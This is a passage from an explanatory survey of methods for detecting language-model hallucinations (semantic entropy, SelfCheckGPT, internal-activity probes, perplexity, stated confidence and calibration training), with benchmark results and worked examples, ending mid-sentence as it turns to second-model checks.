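Step 3.5 Flash suggested three different pets for the same film character, so even someone who hasn't seen the film can tell that it was guessing. A detector can automate this check by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ.

This works because a model picks its words according to probabilities it learned in training. If nearly all the probability is on one answer, the model gives that answer nearly every time. If the probability is spread over many answers, as it was over 365 dates in the birthday example, each attempt is likely to produce a different one. Disagreement therefore suggests that the model is guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because a model can also have learned something false.

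In 2023, Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT, an early detector of this kind, and tested it on biographical texts that GPT-3 had written. SelfCheckGPT checks whether fresh answers support or contradict the original one, as Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of detectors. In one version, a program trained to recognize contradictions estimates, for each sentence of the original, how likely each fresh answer is to contradict it.

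Also in 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues gave the best-known account in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They try to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

### Computing semantic entropy

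Suppose a tenant wants to know how much notice a landlord must give. The detector works as follows:

1. It puts the question to the model ten times, separately, so that no answer can influence the next.
2. It sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. "60 days" and "The landlord must give sixty days' notice" go into one group. A language model, or a smaller program trained to recognize entailment, makes this decision.
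3. It works out each group's share of the answers, $p$.
4. It computes the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If four of the ten answers are "60 days", three are "30 days" and three are "90 days", the terms are 0.367, 0.361 and 0.361, so $H$ is about 1.09 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). If all ten answers mean the same thing, the only share is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0.

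| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | 1.09 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Without the second step, ten rewordings of one answer would look like ten different answers. Some versions also weight each answer by the probability the model gave it. These probabilities were not available for GPT-4 at the time, so Farquhar and colleagues counted its answers, as in the example. On other models, counting worked about as well as weighting.

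The detector can put compatible answers in separate groups. One model, asked when a British broadcaster had launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the detector formed two groups and treated a correct answer as doubtful.

Semantic entropy also scores the question, not the particular answer the user received. If nine answers are "60 days" and one is "30 days", the entropy is a low 0.33 even if the tenant received "30 days". SelfCheckGPT would do better because it compares the tenant's own answer with the others, and most of them contradict it.

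### Splitting a long answer into claims

Chatbots often reply with several paragraphs. If a model writes somebody's biography twice, the second sentence may be about their family in one version and their profession in the other, even though the two versions don't contradict each other.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore have a language model break the text into single claims and, for each claim, write questions that it answers. For "She was born in Leeds", one question might be "Where was she born?" The original model then answers each question three more times, and the detector computes the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. If the new answers are Leeds, York and Hull, they and the original claim form groups of two, one and one, and the entropy is 1.04. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions.

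Researchers tested this method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online, after labeling 150 claims as true or false by hand. The method separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It shows a lay user which claim to doubt, but it requires at least three extra answers to every question about every claim.

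### Results from 2024 and 2026

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on short answers to five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. Six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered from memory in about a sentence. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. The average was 0.698 for the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true, 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

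Unlike semantic entropy, that classifier can in principle catch errors that a model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues infer from its lower score that arbitrary errors are one of the main kinds. The score is weak evidence for this at best, since the classifier may just have been poor at catching both kinds. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University, said in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* that the work "only covers one little corner of this space".

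Semantic entropy has done worse on broader tests. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 sets of questions and tasks, mainly using four open models from the Llama and Qwen families with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC across those four models. Perplexity, in the last column, needs no repeated answers. It is high when the model assigned low probability to the words of its original answer.

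| Task | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.71–0.79 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.76–0.91 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.54–0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.56–0.69 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.55 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.67–0.77 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.52–0.56 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Average of all 17 sets | 0.58–0.62 | 0.62–0.70 | 0.65–0.73 |

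On trivia, semantic entropy came fairly close to its 2024 average, but on mathematics and summaries it was barely better than guessing. The way the benchmark applies it probably explains some of the weak results. The detector received five answers instead of ten and grouped them without splitting them into claims, so it may put two correct solutions to a mathematics problem in different groups if they take different steps. The benchmark also weights each answer by its total probability, which can vary so much among long answers that one of the five gets nearly all the weight.

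SelfCheckGPT used the same five answers and did better on average than this version of semantic entropy for all four models, so repeated answers contain more information than this version extracts. But perplexity matched or beat both methods on average for three of the four models, with far less computation. On a small Llama model, checking up to 100 answers took 4.5 seconds with perplexity and about 444 seconds with semantic entropy. However, someone using a chatbot through its website can repeat a question but usually cannot see the probabilities that perplexity requires.

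*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) got even worse results with four very small models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On 600 answers, measuring the overlap among five replies gave an AUROC of 0.638. Semantic entropy gave 0.527 after Cherif reversed its scores. Without the reversal, it would have scored about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Cherif attributes this to models this small repeating common misconceptions when they are wrong and varying their answers more when they are right.

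These models are far weaker than current chatbots. The best evidence on a stronger model comes from Kalai and colleagues, who tested an answer-twice safeguard on GPT-5. We infer from their scores that it cut wrong answers from 44% of the questions to 14%. As a detector, it caught about two thirds of the errors and flagged one right answer in seven, for an AUROC of about 0.77, which is good for a single repetition. But a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong.

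### Newer variants

Most of the recent work refines how detectors measure disagreement. Some variants replace the all-or-nothing grouping with degrees of similarity, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" would count as close. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simpler measure that scores each word of an answer by how often it, or a word very close in meaning, appears in the repeated answers.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, correct for uncertainty in the probabilities of the answers. They use mathematics from quantum physics to estimate how much each probability would shift under a small disturbance, and adjust the unstable ones toward a less confident value. They also replace the entropy formula with $-\ln \sum_i p_i^2$, which gives 1.08 for the 4, 3 and 3 split. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods in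 116 experiments, which used short questions and models of at most 13 billion parameters.

When all the answers fall into one group, that group's share is 1 and both formulas give zero, so refining the formula doesn't help. Other variants reword the question between attempts, which may change an answer that depends on the wording. Some put the question to different models (covered under the tests of second models). To avoid asking the question repeatedly, researchers have also trained probes that predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer.

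### Errors that repeat

Deutsch and Oca, who tested the Duke students, first measured how consistently GPT-5.1 made its errors. They gave it screenshots of 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics. They asked each question 100 times in separate sessions, with the usual randomness on, and allowed only single-letter answers.

GPT-5.1 was right in 76% of the trials. It answered eleven questions correctly every time. On three it was never right, and on two of those it chose the same wrong option in all 100 trials. A detector based on repetition would give these two questions a score of zero, the same as the eleven that the model always got right. The model was therefore wrong on two of the 13 questions (15%) that it answered with perfect consistency, and those two account for 200 of its 475 wrong answers.

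It did worse on 26 questions about electricity and magnetism, getting 57% right. On one question, it never chose the correct option and chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A detector that takes ten samples on that question would get ten identical answers about a quarter of the time ($0.87^{10} \approx 0.25$). With five samples, the answers would all match about half the time.

These figures are better treated as a warning than as an estimate of how often the problem occurs, because they rest on only two questions out of 20 and the model may have misread some of the diagrams. The test also includes wrong options that match common misconceptions, which a model could learn from its training text. Newer models may get both questions right.

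Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answer a larger set of general-knowledge questions ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. The share with zero semantic entropy could be higher, because that measure also counts wrong answers that differ only in wording as the same.

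A practical detector has to tolerate some disagreement between answers, so it misses some errors that vary as well as those the model repeats every time. Li, Dai and Li set the cutoff so that 80% of right answers passed. At that cutoff, 33.7% of wrong answers to real Google queries also passed, as did 30.3% of wrong answers to the general-knowledge questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and the 33.7% rate applies. The detector would flag 33 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. About 2% of the unflagged answers would still be wrong, compared with 5% of all answers.

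Li, Dai and Li then tried to make the errors less stable. They trained models on several phrasings of each correct answer, hoping that a model trained to vary its wording would also vary its guesses. The share of wrong answers that passed fell to 19.0% on the Google queries and 22.4% on the general-knowledge questions. The best result came from a Qwen model, whose AUROC on trivia rose from 0.732 to 0.839, but its accuracy fell from 59% to 53%. A milder version of the training taught the model to prefer varied sets of answers to repetitive ones, and reached an AUROC of 0.807 with no loss of accuracy. The training can only expose an error if the model gives other answers some probability. A model that has firmly learned an outdated interest rate may just learn to state that rate in different ways.

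It is uncertain how common stable errors are in the best current models, but their share of all errors probably grows as models learn to abstain when unsure.

### How tests of detectors can mislead

Researchers who test a detector on thousands of answers rarely label them by hand. Many have instead used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined the common rule that an answer with a ROUGE score below 0.3 counts as a hallucination.

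The rule penalizes long answers. Suppose the question is "Which country has fado as its national music?" and the reference answer is "Portugal". The reply "Fado is the national music of Portugal" contains all of the reference, but only one of its seven words matches. ROUGE combines these two proportions into a score of 0.25, so the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination. The rule would also accept the wrong date "1 October 1989" when the reference is "1 October 1998", because two of the three words match.

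Janiak and colleagues had three people judge each of 200 answers, including many on which ROUGE and a language model acting as judge disagreed. When ROUGE labeled an answer as wrong, people agreed only 40% of the time. The language model, GPT-4o mini, did better at 74%. (The deliberate choice of disputed answers probably makes both look worse than they would on a random sample.)

Better labels greatly changed the results for some detectors. For a Mistral model on Google queries, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the language model's labels. This is a drop of 31% from the original score. Janiak and colleagues report 45.9% because they divide by the lower score. Semantic entropy's scores changed less. Its average AUROC over three sets of questions fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for the Mistral model and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for a Llama model.

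They also found that the mean and spread of answer length often predicted hallucinations at least as well as semantic entropy did. Some of the link between length and hallucination may be real, since a model might ramble when it has no answer. But if the labels also depend on length, any detector that responds to length will score well, whether or not it can recognize an error. A new detector should therefore have to beat a word count on answers that people have checked.

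The newer benchmarks mostly avoid using word overlap to label answers, but *OpenHalDet* takes its labels from GPT-4o mini, so the labels still contain mistakes. Random labelling mistakes make a good detector look worse than it is. The benchmarks also differ on abstentions, which Janiak and colleagues count as hallucinations and Li, Fang and colleagues leave out.

*OpenHalDet* uses the test data to decide whether high or low scores from a detector count as suspicious, which makes weak detectors look better. None of its reported AUROC figures is below 0.5. With this method, a detector that assigned scores at random would average somewhat more than 0.5, and at least 0.58 on one programming task with only 33 answers. A user with a single answer can't find out whether a high or a low score is suspicious.

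Pooling different kinds of questions can mislead even more. Cherif's 600 answers came in equal parts from three question sets. The share of wrong answers was 93% for common misconceptions, 74% for Google queries and 2.5% for school science. A program that used only the set a question came from, and ignored the answer, would have an AUROC of about 0.91 on the pooled answers. The best detector in the study, which asked the model to rate its own answer, had an AUROC of only 0.688.

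Researchers have tested many of these detectors on short trivia questions, which are among the easiest cases. These questions usually have one correct answer of a few words, so disagreement is easy to recognize. The correct answer to a tenant's question about a deposit may include conditions and exceptions, and two good replies may emphasize different ones.

Computing a semantic entropy score requires no labeled answers, but deciding whether a score of 0.69 is high enough to flag does, and the best cutoff depends on the questions. Cherif chose cutoffs on one set of questions and tried them on the others, using the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. Averaged over six detectors, cutoffs chosen on the misconception questions scored 0.85 on those questions, 0.82 on Google queries and 0.06 on school science. Flagging every answer would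 have scored 0.96, 0.85 and 0.05, so the detectors did worse than that on the first two sets and only slightly better on the third. A company could choose a better cutoff for questions about leases by having lawyers check a sample of its chatbot's answers, but the tenant can only repeat the question and see whether the answer changes.

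## Tests of a model's internal signals and its stated confidence

Asking a question ten times is slow, and it can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. Other detectors work from a single answer. Some use the model's internal activity, which is the set of numbers it computes while producing each word. Only someone running the model can record these. Others use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it chose, which some companies make available to programmers. The easiest signal to get is the model's statement of how sure it is, because anybody can ask for it.

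In the *OpenHalDet* benchmark, Li and colleagues tested all of these on the same answers from four open models. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The "probability of true" is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

| Signal | Access needed | Questions | Mathematics | News summaries | Use of software tools |
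|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on labeled answers | Internal activity | 0.74–0.81 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Perplexity | Word probabilities | 0.67–0.76 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Probability of "true" | Word probabilities | 0.68–0.77 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.59–0.64 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Stated confidence | None | 0.62–0.68 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.50–0.69 |

The signal available to every user is the weakest. The probe's lead comes partly from being trained on labeled answers from the same collections as the test questions.

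### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that several of these studies use, the list has 8,192 numbers and there are 80 layers. Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect statements labeled true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".
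2. Run each one through the model and record the numbers at one layer, usually at the last word.
3. Find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for false statements and low for true ones.
4. Record the same numbers for a new text and compute the same sum.

In symbols, the probe's estimate that a text is false is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers often fit one probe per layer and compare them. In *DePass* (2025), probes in the middle and later layers often classified more than 90% of held-out statements correctly.

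Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early test of language models' internal signals in 2023. They trained a small neural network on true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, then tested it on a subject left out of the training. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model.

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method without labels in 2022. They turned each question into two opposite statements, one of which had to be true, and looked for a probe whose estimates for the two, $p^+$ and $p^-$, made this quantity small:

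$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two estimates add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Truth has this pattern, but so does any other property that a statement has and its opposite lacks. The method also can't determine which end of its scale means "true". On the benchmark's questions its AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.62.

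In 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which are trained on semantic entropy scores instead of human labels. The probes scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the same questions. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss every error that semantic entropy misses.

### Finding invented names in long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false details, so one score for the whole text isn't much help. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each word as the model writes it, concentrating on names, dates, citations and similar details.

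For training data, the researchers had several open models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each detail as supported or not. In a test with planted errors, it caught 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as unsupported. These labels are good enough to train the probes, but their errors limit how precisely anyone can measure the probes' accuracy.

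The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The stronger probe also slightly adjusts the model, which can change its answers a little.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe | Errors the stronger probe caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
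| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

Suppose a long answer about tenancy law contains 50 names, dates and cases, of which five are invented. At the rates in the first row, the probe would highlight three or four of the invented details and four or five of the genuine ones. A tenant would have about eight things to look up instead of 50, though one or two inventions would remain unmarked. The probe could also miss the error when the chatbot cites a real court case for a rule that the case did not establish, since every detail in such a sentence exists.

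These probes transferred well to the medical and mathematical questions, which were not in the training data. Probes trained only on short trivia answers did worse, scoring about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers. Obeso and colleagues also used probes on one model to check text from another, and AUROC typically changed by only 0.02 to 0.04. That is surprising if a probe measures the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, because these probes were reading a different model.

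### How well probes work on new topics

Transfer was much worse in other tests. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran 22 detectors on six collections of right and wrong answers. A probe trained on one collection, HaluBench, had an AUROC of 0.80 on other HaluBench answers. Its AUROC fell to 0.60 on common misconceptions, 0.52 on answers based on supplied documents and 0.48 on legal questions. A probe trained on medical answers had an AUROC of 0.33 on HaluBench, so it tended to rate right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. A user asking a new kind of question could not tell that this had happened.

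Hussain and Kantarcioglu also show that some high scores have little to do with hallucination. In four of the collections, the text given to the model contained both the correct answer and the wrong one. On one of these, comparing the wording of answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 without a language model. Their own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

Their results also need some caution. They describe every detector as close to chance on the document-based answers, but their table lists one at 0.78. Each collection also has the same number of wrong answers for all 12 models, which suggests that the models were mostly reading existing answers instead of writing their own.

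Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers about many subjects, which probably explains part of the difference. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but not between very different ones. Even measures of internal activity that need no training work better in some subjects than in others. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), the best measure for each subject reached 0.92 on badly wrong answers in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting.

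### Truth, uncertainty or familiarity

Researchers disagree about whether a successful probe detects truth, the model's uncertainty, or its familiarity with the topic. Models are right more often when they are certain or the topic is familiar, so a probe that detects any of the three could have a high AUROC.

Most of the evidence that probes track truth comes from simple statements. *Social Priors* (2026) trained a single probe on statements about cities and Spanish translations, including negated ones so that the probe could not succeed by reacting to the word "not". On 200 other statements, it scored 0.94 to 1.00 in 15 versions of a Qwen model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on a broad multiple-choice exam than probes trained on the exam itself.

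Probes that transfer in this way must be detecting some general property, but that property may not be truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own probes, which also transferred well, may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the property as agreement with most of the training examples. True statements about the location of Paris have this property, but so does a misconception that most websites repeat.

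A stronger argument is that internal activity sometimes contains a right answer that the model doesn't give. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported such cases in 2025, and *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts them as evidence that ordinary text generation leaves useful information unused. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a more controlled test. A model gets a list of an ant's moves on a grid and a claimed final position. The wrong positions come from other lists, so the position alone doesn't show whether the claim is correct. On short lists, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own output. On lists too long for the model to follow, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. The probe found extra information only where the model could partly do the task.

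The same work found that when models write answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text predict errors at least as well as probes do. One reason may be that much of what probes detect is how hard the question is. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) predicted a model's failures from how often five other models failed on the same question. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the model's own activity. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) suggests checking for this directly by training a probe on a different model's activity as it processes the same question. The first model's activity contains private information about its answer only if it predicts whether the answer is correct better than the other model's activity does.

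Difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity early in the reasoning added little beyond difficulty, but still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A detector that measured only difficulty would show the user the same score for both answers.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, make the best case for the familiarity explanation. They gave two open models 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model that has learned to connect Obama with Chicago may wrongly answer "Chicago". If the sentence is about an obscure person, the model may just pick a plausible city. To tell these errors apart, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence. If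 this changed the prediction a lot, they counted the error as based on a learned association.

For Llama 3 8B, a probe separated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93 when the errors had no such association, but only 0.69 when they were based on one. Some of this gap is expected, because the errors were sorted by the model's internal behavior and the second group was chosen for behaving like right answers. But the AUROC also fell, from 0.87 to 0.48, when the test used the number of Wikipedia page views for the subject, which was not used to sort the errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something it has learned, whether or not that is true.

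The errors that are harder to detect made up about 1% of the errors on the least-known subjects and 29% on the best-known ones. A probe may therefore help a tenant less with a question about a famous law than with one about an obscure local rule, although the model will probably be right more often about the famous law.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether probes trained only on correctness track the truth or the model's own opinion of its answer. Lu had four models answer questions and then asked each one whether its answer was correct. Lu then compared right answers that a model had rejected with wrong answers that it had endorsed. When a probe was trained on mathematics and tested on film actors, or the other way around, it favored the endorsed wrong answer in 57% to 87% of comparisons.

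Lu picked questions on which a model gave both right and wrong answers and judged them confidently, so the result does not show how often probes fail in ordinary use. In most cases the model's judgment is correct, so a probe that follows it is also correct. The probe fails when the model judges a wrong answer to be right, which is when the user most needs the probe.

A probe that detects an error may not predict whether that error will make the final answer wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes had an AUROC above 0.98 for detecting errors that researchers had inserted, but only 0.47 to 0.53, about chance, for predicting whether those errors would lead to a wrong final answer.

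Probes seem to track something close to truth for simple facts that a model has learned, but when the model makes a mistake, they mostly detect whether it was guessing. They also catch some firmly learned errors, as the 0.69 in the Llama test shows, but far fewer than their headline scores suggest.

### Why average word probability is a weak sign of truth

The formula for perplexity averages the logarithms of the word probabilities:

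$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $p_t$ is the probability of word $t$. If every word had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1.

The average can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant the notice period in a ten-word sentence. Nine words have a probability of 0.99 each, and the number of days is a guess with a probability of 0.2. The perplexity is about 1.19. A correct sentence would have the same perplexity if its ten words each had a probability of 0.84 because there were several good ways to phrase it.

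Word probabilities also depend on the associations a model has learned, whether or not they are true. In tests by Cheang and colleagues, the probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.86 for separating right answers from errors that were not based on a learned association. For errors that were, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

Newer methods look beyond the average. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, measure how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words at each point in the answer. They take the average and the highest value, and compare both with the values found in other answers. In the supervised version those answers are known to be correct. Their score is

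$$CES = \sqrt{F(\text{average}) \cdot F(\text{highest})}$$

where $F$ is the share of values in the reference answers that are no higher. If the tenant's answer has an average at the 60th percentile and a peak at the 99th, the score is 0.77. An answer with the same average and a peak at the 65th percentile gets 0.62.

The gain over perplexity is tiny. Averaged over the eight sets of questions that Villani and colleagues report, the version without labels scored 0.665 on Llama 3 8B and 0.678 on GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.660 and 0.674 for perplexity. The gain over semantic entropy, which relies on repeated questioning, is larger, as semantic entropy averaged 0.637 and 0.578 on the two models. Villani and colleagues also tested the method on the same answers they had used as the reference. They acknowledge that no version of it can help when a model is confidently wrong, and that it works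 poorly on answers of fewer than about ten words.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) describes a way to limit false alarms by using the model's own correct answers to set the detector's cutoff. In the simplest case, a developer scores how suspicious 999 of these answers look, then flags a new answer only if at most 99 of them look at least as suspicious. The detector will then wrongly flag about 10% of correct answers to similar questions. The method doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch many errors, and the 10% rate may not hold for other kinds of questions.

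### Asking the model how sure it is

Researchers ask a model to give a confidence percentage with each answer, then compute the calibration error from those percentages. In 2025, the first results from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, showed calibration errors above 70% for every model, because the models got fewer than 15% of the questions right but usually stated high confidence.

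The final stage of training can make a model's calibration worse. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam before and after this stage, and reported in 2023 that the calibration error of the model's answer probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

A stated percentage may also reflect how committed a model is to its answer rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes experiments in which models answered a question, stated their confidence and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. The stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, while adjusted word probabilities tracked correctness. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes had lower calibration error than the open models' stated confidence, so some information about correctness was available inside the models but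 did not reach the user.

Rephrasing the request may not recover the information missing from a model's stated confidence. *Knowing Without Naming* concludes that verbal reports lose information however one asks for them. A yes or no shows which reply was more likely, but not whether its probability was 51% or 99%. In that paper, the probability of the answer "true" predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84.

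Hallucination rates of current commercial models on AA-Omniscience range from 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 57% for Claude Fable 5.2. The range reflects differences in caution, which is separate from calibration because a cautious model may withhold many answers that would have been right. The test by Kalai and colleagues comes closer to measuring calibration, and all four models tested fell short of the 75% threshold in their instructions.

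### Training for calibration and abstention

Developers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. One suitable reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$, the expected penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$. Its slope with respect to $q$ is $2(q-p)$, so the penalty is smallest, and the expected reward highest, when $q = p$. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and about 0.24 if it states 95%.

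The separate reward for correct answers is also necessary, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. When the reward is included, a model that states its confidence accurately receives $p^2$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is correct, so answers that are more likely to be correct always have a higher average reward.

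In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues found that a reward of this kind improved calibration without lowering accuracy, whereas ordinary training on right and wrong answers made calibration worse. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* applied a related method to a four-billion-parameter model. After training on mathematics, the model's calibration error on factual questions was about as low as that of much larger commercial models from 2025, although it knew far fewer of the answers. This supports the view that a language model's ability to judge its own answers is partly separate from its knowledge of the subject.

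Another approach teaches a model to decide before answering whether it can solve a problem or should pass it on. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to teach this to six open models. Rewarding correct decisions raised the macro-F1 of the models' decisions on mathematics problems from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89, and on average the models kept all of their problem-solving ability. Training them to imitate the correct labels left them with about a third of that ability. On science questions, the rewarded models reached a macro-F1 of only 0.57–0.69.

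The definition of "can solve" is generous, though. A math problem counted if at least one of five attempts was right, so a user who receives a single attempt could still get a wrong answer to a problem that the model had correctly classified as one it can solve.

Training a model to abstain can make it refuse many questions it would have answered correctly. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions it had answered wrongly without relying on a learned association. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to this kind of error, but only 28% of those that had led to errors based on an association. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. If these rates applied to their whole collection of questions, the share of the model's answers that were right would rise from 29% to 51%. Errors based on an association would rise from 16%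 of all errors to 43% of the remaining ones. The user would therefore see fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be hard to detect.

Using a probe to stop doubtful answers also loses correct ones. Obeso and colleagues had a model abstain whenever the probe scored any word in its answer above a cutoff. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way lost about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical. GPT-5's answer-twice safeguard lost only about one correct answer in seven, though the comparison is rough because the models and questions differ.

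Whether such losses are worthwhile depends on what the user can do next. A tenant who gets no answer can ask an adviser, and may be better off than one who follows a wrong answer and loses a deposit. Someone with no adviser may prefer a doubtful answer, as long as it comes with an honest estimate of its reliability.

### What an ordinary user can obtain

Through a commercial chatbot's website, a person can ask for its confidence but usually cannot see the other two signals. Programmers can get word probabilities from some companies, while others withhold them, as Villani and colleagues note. The company that runs a chatbot can record everything and could show the results of a probe next to each answer. (How people react to such warnings is a matter for the experiments on interfaces.)

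Someone with the skill and a powerful computer can also run an open model and attach a probe to it. Obeso and colleagues published their training data, and their cross-model results suggest that such a probe could check text copied from a chatbot. But probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognize their errors. The researchers also did not test the method on the best commercial systems.

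Everyone else has access to only one of these three signals, the stated percentage. Its AUROC is typically about 0.65 for the open models on factual questions, so it separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly. If a chatbot tells a tenant that it is 90% sure of its answer about a deposit, the tenant has learned little about whether that answer is wrong.

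## Tests of using a second model as a check

A person who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask a different chatbot the same question. This takes seconds and requires no access to either model's internal activity. Companies run similar checks on a larger scale by using a "judge" model to rate another model's answers or having a panel of models vote. All these checks assume that models make different mistakes, because agreement between sources that make the same mistakes is little evidence that an answer is correct, as Goldman showed for human experts.

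### When two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest case, in which two models separately judge whether a claim is true. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let $r$ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

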